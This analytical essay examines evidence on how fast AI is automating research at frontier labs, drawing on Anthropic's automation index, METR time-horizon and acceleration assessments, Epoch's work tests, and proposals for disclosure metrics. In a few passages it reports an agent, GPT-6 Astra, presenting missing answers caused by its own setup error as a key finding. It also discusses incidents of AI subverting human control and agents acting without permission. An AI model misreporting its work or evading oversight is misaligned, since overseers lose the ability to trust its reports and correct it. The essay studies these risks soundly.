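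Anthropic has better evidence, since its judge assesses what people did in a particular month, while Epoch's ratings are informed opinion. But Epoch didn't build its list from written records, so a decision such as whether to scale up a training recipe has its own entry even if nobody writes it down. Outsiders can also read the list, dispute a rating, and apply it to any lab. This matters because, according to Anthropic itself, AI labs have no common way of measuring automation (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers*, 2026).

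Epoch's finer divisions also capture differences between tasks that a single share would miss. At OpenAI, for instance, agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve finished models. If an index combined these tasks in one category, the level assigned to it would fit neither.

Epoch hoped that others would find better ways to rate tasks, and suggested sorting labs' internal usage logs by task. Anthropic could match each of its 378 categories to one of Epoch's sixty-odd tasks. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, outsiders could compare the labs task by task without the labs first having to agree on weights.

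### Why 26% doesn't give a date for 100%

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. If the trend continued, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the research would be "plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027". Todd adds that other methods give similar results, and Mowshowitz considers such dates realistic.

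They may be right, but the index gives their dates very little support. Take February's share as 1% and August's as 26%. Several simple curves pass exactly through both points:

| Curve | Months after August until 50% | Months after August until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling at a constant rate | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | 3.0 | Never |
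| Straight line | 5.8 | 15.4 |

If the doubling time stays constant, the index reaches 100% in mid-November 2026, a date that has already passed. If growth is linear, it reaches 100% in early 2028. There is nothing about the index that suggests linear growth, and a share that starts near zero and can't exceed 100% rarely grows linearly for long.

More data from the months in between would help rule out some of these curves, but it would do little to separate the two S-curves, because they are only half a percentage point apart in May 2026 (5.6% and 6.1%). The two diverge later, when it becomes clear whether the remaining work resembles the work Claude already leads.

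February's figure is the least reliable, and "under 1%" is also imprecise. If the true figure was 0.1%, the S-curve that levels off at 100% reaches 90% in 3.3 months instead of 5.5, so a difference of less than one percentage point shortens that time by 40%.

The AI-led share of research could level off if agents take over some phases of the work but not others. Suppose building, running and analyzing make up 60% of the work, and agents soon lead all of it while people keep deciding, designing and communicating. The AI-led share would rise quickly and then stop at 60%, but until then its curve would look much like that of a lab on its way to 100%. Agents might well learn to do the remaining work too, but how quickly they took over repairs is weak evidence of when that will happen. Forecasters would do better to extrapolate each phase separately, since a flat line for "decide" would show that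 the average was misleading.

Epoch hopes that an improved version of its ratings could support extrapolation, but it sees two difficulties. Forecasters would need to know which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply, and automation may create new tasks. Measuring the share of work done by AI doesn't help with either difficulty. For example, it doesn't show whether the last 5% of the work is paperwork or deciding what to build next.

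If the score reached 100%, Claude would lead every task on July's list, but a person would still supervise and approve each one. Full automation requires level 5, where the August figure was zero, so there is no growth rate to extrapolate. The step from level 4 to level 5 may also work differently from the step from 3 to 4. A lab can move a task to level 4 once agents are good enough to be worth supervising. To move it to level 5 deliberately, the lab must be willing to stop supervising, which depends on the agents' ability, on trust, and on how serious a mistake would be. A task could also move toward level 5 through neglect. Agents already write more than their supervisors can comfortably read, so approval may become a formality, and a task rated level 4 would then be close to level 5 in practice.

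Company policy can also change the index. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the labs coordinate on slowing down. A lab could lower its score by requiring engineers to direct each step, even as its models improved, or raise it by telling them not to.

For the same reason, the index can't test predictions about what AI will be able to do. In October 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an unnamed contact at Anthropic expected AI to beat human researchers at AI research within nine months, but he didn't explain what "beating" them meant. EconoTimes objects that the index isn't evidence for or against this, because it records how Anthropic divides its work, not how well Claude does research compared with people. An agent could lead a task that it does somewhat worse than a good researcher would, because it is cheap and the researcher is busy. An agent that is better than any researcher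 at choosing experiments could still have a low rating for that task if nobody lets it choose.

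## Tests of what agents can do on research tasks

Tests measure what a lab could delegate to agents, while the R&D Automation Index records what Anthropic actually delegates. In a test, someone gives an agent a task and grades the result, whether or not staff would have trusted the agent with the work.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, usually given for a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

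*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a 4-hour horizon at 80%.

Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, when it doubled every four months, so progress appears to have slowed.

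In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gain between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

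Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every four months, a 2.3-fold error equals about five months of progress, which matters a lot to someone deciding what to delegate today but much less to a forecaster.

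A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a researcher can hand over 12 hours of their own work. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like new hires. If someone who knew the codebase needed a fifth of the time, a ten-hour test task would take that person two hours. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when a computer scores it.

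### Running out of tasks

METR enlarged its set of tasks at the start of 2026, but reported in February that models already passed almost all of them. Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When a model fails only a few tasks, those few largely determine its horizon, and the choice of statistical method matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

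Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $150 an hour, METR pays $18,000 for one data point. Open-ended tasks also need experts to score them, because a computer can't.

METR added both kinds of task for its November 2026 update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

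How bad the first result is depends on how often METR's staff reject one another's designs. But a plausible reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. It rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer, whereas people may not learn for months whether a research direction was good.

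### When people become better value than agents

In July 2026 METR proposed another measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the person achieves more on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, this measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of computing power for experiments.

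METR tried measuring expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR inferred that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran agents six times, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. Human work worth $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, so the best agent had cut roughly one second from the training time at the $3,000 mark.

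METR compares optimization to picking apples to explain why an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not bring the same gain when run again. Agents pick the low fruit quickly, so a second agent finds little left, while people can reach higher branches. If agents could reach those branches as cheaply as people, the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

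Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it timed their final code again. Training times vary at random, so an agent that tries many useless changes and keeps the fastest result will appear to improve. With 100 useless changes and random variation of 0.3% (one standard deviation), the best would look about 0.75% faster. A real speedup of that size would cost almost $1,900 in human work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions.

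The dollar figures are rough because METR had so little data on human effort. Its agents also used chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have changed the horizons much. The agents worked alone, which is a bigger limitation for judging delegation. A person who directs an agent, as researchers at the labs do, might achieve far more than either would separately.

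### Why code that runs 52 times faster doesn't speed up training 52-fold

Anthropic's own optimization test produced much larger gains. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Reaching 52-fold would take 11 to 23 hours if the researcher could keep quadrupling the speed at that pace, but it would probably take longer because people tend to find the easy gains first.

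Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the result is not a real-world training speed-up. A program that uses only one of eight available chips might run nearly eight times faster after a single change, but a lab's main training code is unlikely to be that inefficient.

The NanoGPT runs also involved speeding up the training of a small model, but they began from code that people had already improved through dozens of speed records. METR used different models and a different setup, but the starting code probably explains most of the difference between a 52-fold gain and one of about 1%. Agents with Mythos Preview's skill could save researchers a lot of time on new experimental code that nobody has tuned, but the 52-fold gain doesn't measure how much they could speed up the training of the next Claude.

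### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic also tested a small part of research judgment. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

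| Moments tested | Model | Model's choice preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 129 where the researcher went astray | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% |
| The same 129 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |
| 127 where the researcher's move was strong | Claude models | About 20% |

The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more moments out of 129, which is encouraging but not a large number. Anthropic also chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement.

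The results for the strong moves show what would happen if a lab let the model make every decision. Let *e* be the share of moments at which researchers go astray. If Mythos Preview also wins 20% of the remaining moments, the judge would prefer its choice in a share of

0.64*e* + 0.20(1 − *e*)

of all moments. This exceeds one half only if *e* is above 68%. If researchers go astray one time in ten, the judge would prefer the model's choice 24% of the time. The model could still be a useful adviser, provided that researchers can recognize when its suggestion is better than their own plan.

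The judge also had uneven information, because it had the results of the researcher's choice but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This probably made the model look too good when the researcher had failed and too bad when the researcher had succeeded. Anthropic could check this by running some of the rejected suggestions.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its employees do. It began in February 2026 with three tasks, and its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported that agents failed all three. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, drafted an article, but after about forty comments over two rounds, the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again.

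In a larger trial in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the work with the criteria it uses for employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

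GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. This kind of failure would be particularly dangerous in a research lab, because someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met its standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious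 about the model judges that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

A model can average 82% and still pass no tasks because one serious fault can make a piece of work unusable. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

The lack of passes is also partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain, however much they improve. How quickly Epoch removes tasks would be a better measure of progress.

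### Where the tests and usage records disagree

Usage records and tests both suggest that agents are better at carrying out research than at directing it. We can't tell from usage records alone whether agents plan badly or people just don't ask them to plan. In the tests, agents had to use judgment, and they often did so poorly.

The two differ on how long a task an agent can finish. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, but in October OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Fitting METR's curve to those two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each band, gives OpenAI a horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is close to Naam's central estimate for OpenAI, which works out to 12 minutes because Naam put a September extrapolation from benchmarks at 26.7 hours,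 133 times that estimate.

At 50% success the gap is much smaller, but it is still at least sevenfold if OpenAI's October models were about as capable as Mythos Preview. A newcomer taking five times as long as an experienced researcher would account for most of a sevenfold gap. The rest could come from vague requests, or from researchers stepping in before the agent had finished. Labs' stronger internal models can't explain the gap, because they should make the real-world horizon longer, which would narrow it.

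The fitted curve for OpenAI is also fairly flat, with *k* at about 0.66, so agents would fail many short tasks too. Errors in the estimated task lengths could flatten the curve. But if the curve is accurate, giving an agent the background knowledge it lacks will improve its reliability more than cutting a project into smaller pieces.

Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended problems seems to conflict with METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful. The likely explanation is that open-ended problems differ in how easy their results are to check. When Claude investigated the crashing training jobs, nobody knew the cause in advance, but everyone could see whether the crashes stopped. There is no such check for a new evaluation, so an expert has to judge whether it measures anything worthwhile. A lab deciding what to delegate next could learn more from how quickly someone can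 tell a good result from a bad one than from how precisely the request specifies the work.

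## Outside assessors and proposals for standard disclosure

Almost every figure on delegation at frontier labs comes from the labs, which decide what to count and what to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting METR examine the records behind some of Anthropic's estimates. METR agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low. But METR thought AI might have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, while Anthropic had told the public that it had not yet done so.

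### A warning set at double speed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains which dangers it watches for in its models and how it will respond to them. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes an early-warning threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) paraphrases its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, and not extra computing power or other inputs.

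The threshold compares the current rate of progress with the past rate, which is different from asking how much slower today's research would be without AI. Suppose a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability. Agents then double the amount of research the staff can do, but the easy improvements have run out, and each further point takes twice as much work. The models still gain 10 points a year, so progress hasn't accelerated and the lab doesn't meet the threshold, even though its models would gain only 5 points without agents. A lab that doubled its gains just by buying more chips wouldn't meet the threshold either.

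Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has replaced its simpler definitions of risk thresholds with more detailed ones. The detail helps, but someone still has to choose a past period for comparison and a way to measure capabilities. Both choices can change whether the threshold is crossed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report a few weeks after the new policy took effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, so by its own account it had not reached the threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 186-page report, adds that Anthropic showed its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly.

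Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.

METR later read a private version of the Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less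 than 2".

That criticism seems fair. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true if the estimate had been 1.2. Readers needed the estimate itself to judge whether Anthropic was near its own threshold. It's also hard to see how "roughly 2" could have helped a competitor more than "less than 2" did.

Less than three months later, Anthropic made a stronger statement to investors, writing in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra points out. If Cotra's paraphrase is accurate, the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. Anthropic might therefore have met the threshold already if it expected to reach double speed soon, although "may" is weaker than saying that it expected to.

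### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR published two documents on November 5, 2026. One reviews what Anthropic wrote in August about automated research. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives a new estimate of how fast the company was improving its models.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists the internal data it saw:

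- metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning
- the amount of training compute in each domain
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts of a future model's metrics

METR called this access unprecedented, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models, like Model 2, may never be released. An outsider who tracks progress by product launches would therefore date some advances too late and miss others.

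*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Anthropic also had reasons to want a flattering result, since it invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it went further than Anthropic had in public. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have steered the outcome, though it could still have influenced it by declining some of METR's requests.

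### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025:

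| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, in the system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer internal models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence the public can't see | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

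At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in nearly two. As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover METR's choice of which models to include, or its assumptions about the tasks. If the interval did cover all the uncertainty, the chance that the true speedup was above 2 would be roughly 40%.

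One of these assumptions is how much harder some tasks are than others. Suppose a lab's best model passes ten more tests than its predecessor, and a year later the next model passes another ten that are harder. Progress looks steady if the second ten were only slightly harder, but looks much faster if they were far harder. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions it tried fit the data about equally well. Benchmarks alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic has doubled its pace.

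METR's choice of baseline could also make its ratio too high or too low. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look bigger, whereas the threshold uses the *fastest* sustained rate. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and 19 a year afterwards, but had once risen by 13 a year for a sustained period. METR's ratio would be 1.9, but the ratio as the threshold defines it would be only about 1.5. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff were already using Claude in more than half their work by August 2025. Progress without any AI might have been slower than METR's baseline, which would make the true ratio higher.

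METR offers two explanations for why the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

Scores for newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

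Another point in the estimate's favour is that the people who made it seem not to have expected such a large speed-up, so they are less likely to have read their own views into ambiguous records. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

All of this applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR's tests have found models much weaker at work that requires judgment, such as designing a useful evaluation. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast on gradable tasks, with a much smaller speedup on tasks that require judgment.

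### METR's guess about AI's share

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun scaling up its training compute faster. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first accelerated in late 2025. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

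The interviews Brinsa describes suggest why they disagree. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though a poll of this kind deserves even less weight. Even if each person did work 12 times faster, the company's progress could still only double, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

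The 80% matters for the threshold's second condition. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the old level. Cotra's paraphrase requires only that the doubling be "plausibly attributable" to AI, and four fifths of it plausibly is. Under a stricter reading, in which AI alone must double the speed, METR's central estimate would fall just short.

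### Low risk and a crossed threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

These two judgments are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Models could double the speed of progress while people still chose the experiments and checked the results. The dispute is about whether Anthropic should already have treated the warning as having been triggered.

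Cotra goes further than METR and believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has read only the public version. Cotra's view also concerns October, when Anthropic had had three more months to speed up.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2 in July. The company's own estimate was just below it, one indicator gave 1.97, and reasonable changes to the analysis shift the result by far more than 0.03. Because the threshold is meant as an early warning, this uncertainty should probably be enough to trigger it. A company that waits until it is sure its pace has doubled will already have spent months progressing at double speed, the period the warning was meant to cover.

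METR's work for the review was more thorough than its work in May. It had found then that Anthropic's previous argument on automated research was inadequately supported, but it had seen much less internal data.

### What the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. In the assessment, it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and might help competitors speed up their own work.

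METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

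How much readers have to take on trust depends on the claim. METR published its estimate from the benchmark index along with the alternatives, so readers can see how easily the number changes and partly check it against scores for the public models. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for claiming that AI causes most of the acceleration, as Cotra notes. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or steep decline in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that Anthropic redacted this analysis as well. Readers therefore have to take on trust the two findings that matter most for what happens next.

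METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it, so publishing everything wouldn't have ended the argument. But extra readers are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because an outsider might think of an explanation that a few METR staff and their Anthropic colleagues had missed.

Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR project. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This is probably because evidence about whether a lab can keep control of its agents reveals less to competitors than evidence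 about how fast it is improving its models. To show the speed of improvement, METR needs the results of the lab's training methods, which are what competitors most want to know.

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, then replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine precisely. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the redacted passages had commercial value and that competitors might learn from them how to speed up their own research.

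Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could get lawmakers the full evidence for one quarter, but it would do little to show whether the pace had changed by the next.

### Assessors who stay

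Some outside assessors now have longer-term access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

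How much the public learns under the new terms will depend on what "narrow" means in practice. The terms of the assessment that METR finished two weeks later let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. If METR's next report from inside Anthropic has similar gaps, the new terms will have made little difference to the public, even if METR's staff see much more.

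OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR now has staff or agreements at both companies, so it could calculate the same figures for each and say whether they are comparable. Outsiders can't do this with the published numbers, as the mismatch between Anthropic's 76% success rate and OpenAI's 46% shows. But the arrangement makes the public's knowledge of two leading labs depend on the judgment of one small nonprofit, and both labs can stop METR from showing its evidence. The other three organizations would be a better check on METR if their agreed scope included the pace of research.

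The US government has asked for auditors as well. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors, so the companies have to choose before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. An audit of controls can establish that a lab reviews its agents' work without measuring how much work the agents do. Unless the standards require figures on automation, these audits may add nothing to what the public knows about delegation. The companies will also hire their own auditors, whereas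 METR takes no payment from the labs it assesses.

### Fourteen metrics

Assessors could compare labs more easily if the labs kept the same records. Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, propose 14 metrics in four groups: experimental, survey, operational and organizational. They recommend that companies, governments and outside researchers focus on 11 that have received relatively little attention. The other three concern the speed of AI progress and human oversight.

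Labs already publish a few of the eleven, at least in part:

| Group | Metric | What labs publish |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | How well AI does on tests of AI research | Regular results, such as Anthropic's code-optimization test |
| Experimental | Randomized trials that compare people and AI | Nothing; METR's trials used open-source developers |
| Survey | Productivity gains that staff report | Occasional results from Anthropic |
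| Survey | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Nothing |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Nothing directly; Anthropic's automation index uses similar records |
| Operational | Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Nothing |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI subverts human control | Some incidents, but no regular count |
| Organizational | Number of researchers | No regular figure; METR saw Anthropic's headcount data |
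| Organizational | How the company divides its computing power | Nothing regular; METR saw Anthropic's training compute by domain |
| Organizational | Capital's share of research spending | In part: OpenAI compares agent use with labor costs |
| Organizational | Lists of what AI has permission to do | Nothing |

The labs publish most about what agents can do and how much people gain from them, and least about which decisions agents influence and which mistakes people miss. The effort needed to collect the information explains only some of this difference. Chan and colleagues think the most feasible places to start on oversight are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists. Counting incidents takes somewhat more effort, and reviewing past oversight takes the most, because someone has to search finished work for errors its reviewers missed.

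Publishing a list of what agents are permitted to do would take especially little extra work, since a lab has to decide this anyway. Suppose that in March a lab's agents need approval to start any training run, and by September they need it only for runs that cost more than $100,000. Readers could learn more about delegation from that change than from a ten-point rise in the share of code the agents write. A permission list would also be hard to inflate, although it shows only what agents may do and not how often they do it.

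Capital's share of spending is a more indirect measure. If a lab spends $60 million a month on chips and $40 million on researchers, capital's share is 60%. If agents replace some of the researchers, the share should rise. But it also rises when chips get more expensive or the lab trains a bigger model, so it could grow even if delegation doesn't.

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful together. They would be seriously concerned if agents took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in the agents' work. Either change alone would be less worrying. Involving agents in more important decisions may be fine if their work is good, and reviewers may be finding more defects only because they have improved.

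### Which figures would help a rival?

McCandlish's argument is partly persuasive. If detailed evidence from Anthropic would show other labs how to speed up, publishing it would speed up the whole field, and Amodei had asked the industry in September to slow down. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead just as it was preparing to sell shares. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed without reading the redacted passages.

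The argument that disclosure would help competitors is also much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A competitor could use a table showing which training methods produced the largest gains to decide where to spend its computing power. It would learn very little about how to copy the results from the number of researchers, or from the share of major decisions in which an agent took part. These figures might lead a rival to invest more in agents, but the labs' own announcements already do that. The need to keep training methods secret therefore doesn't justify withholding most of the metrics that labs leave out.

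Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report figures that are too sensitive to publish to governments in confidence, and that governments could then release totals or averages for the industry. Their candidates are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of computing power and capital's share of spending. No lab fully publishes any of these figures.

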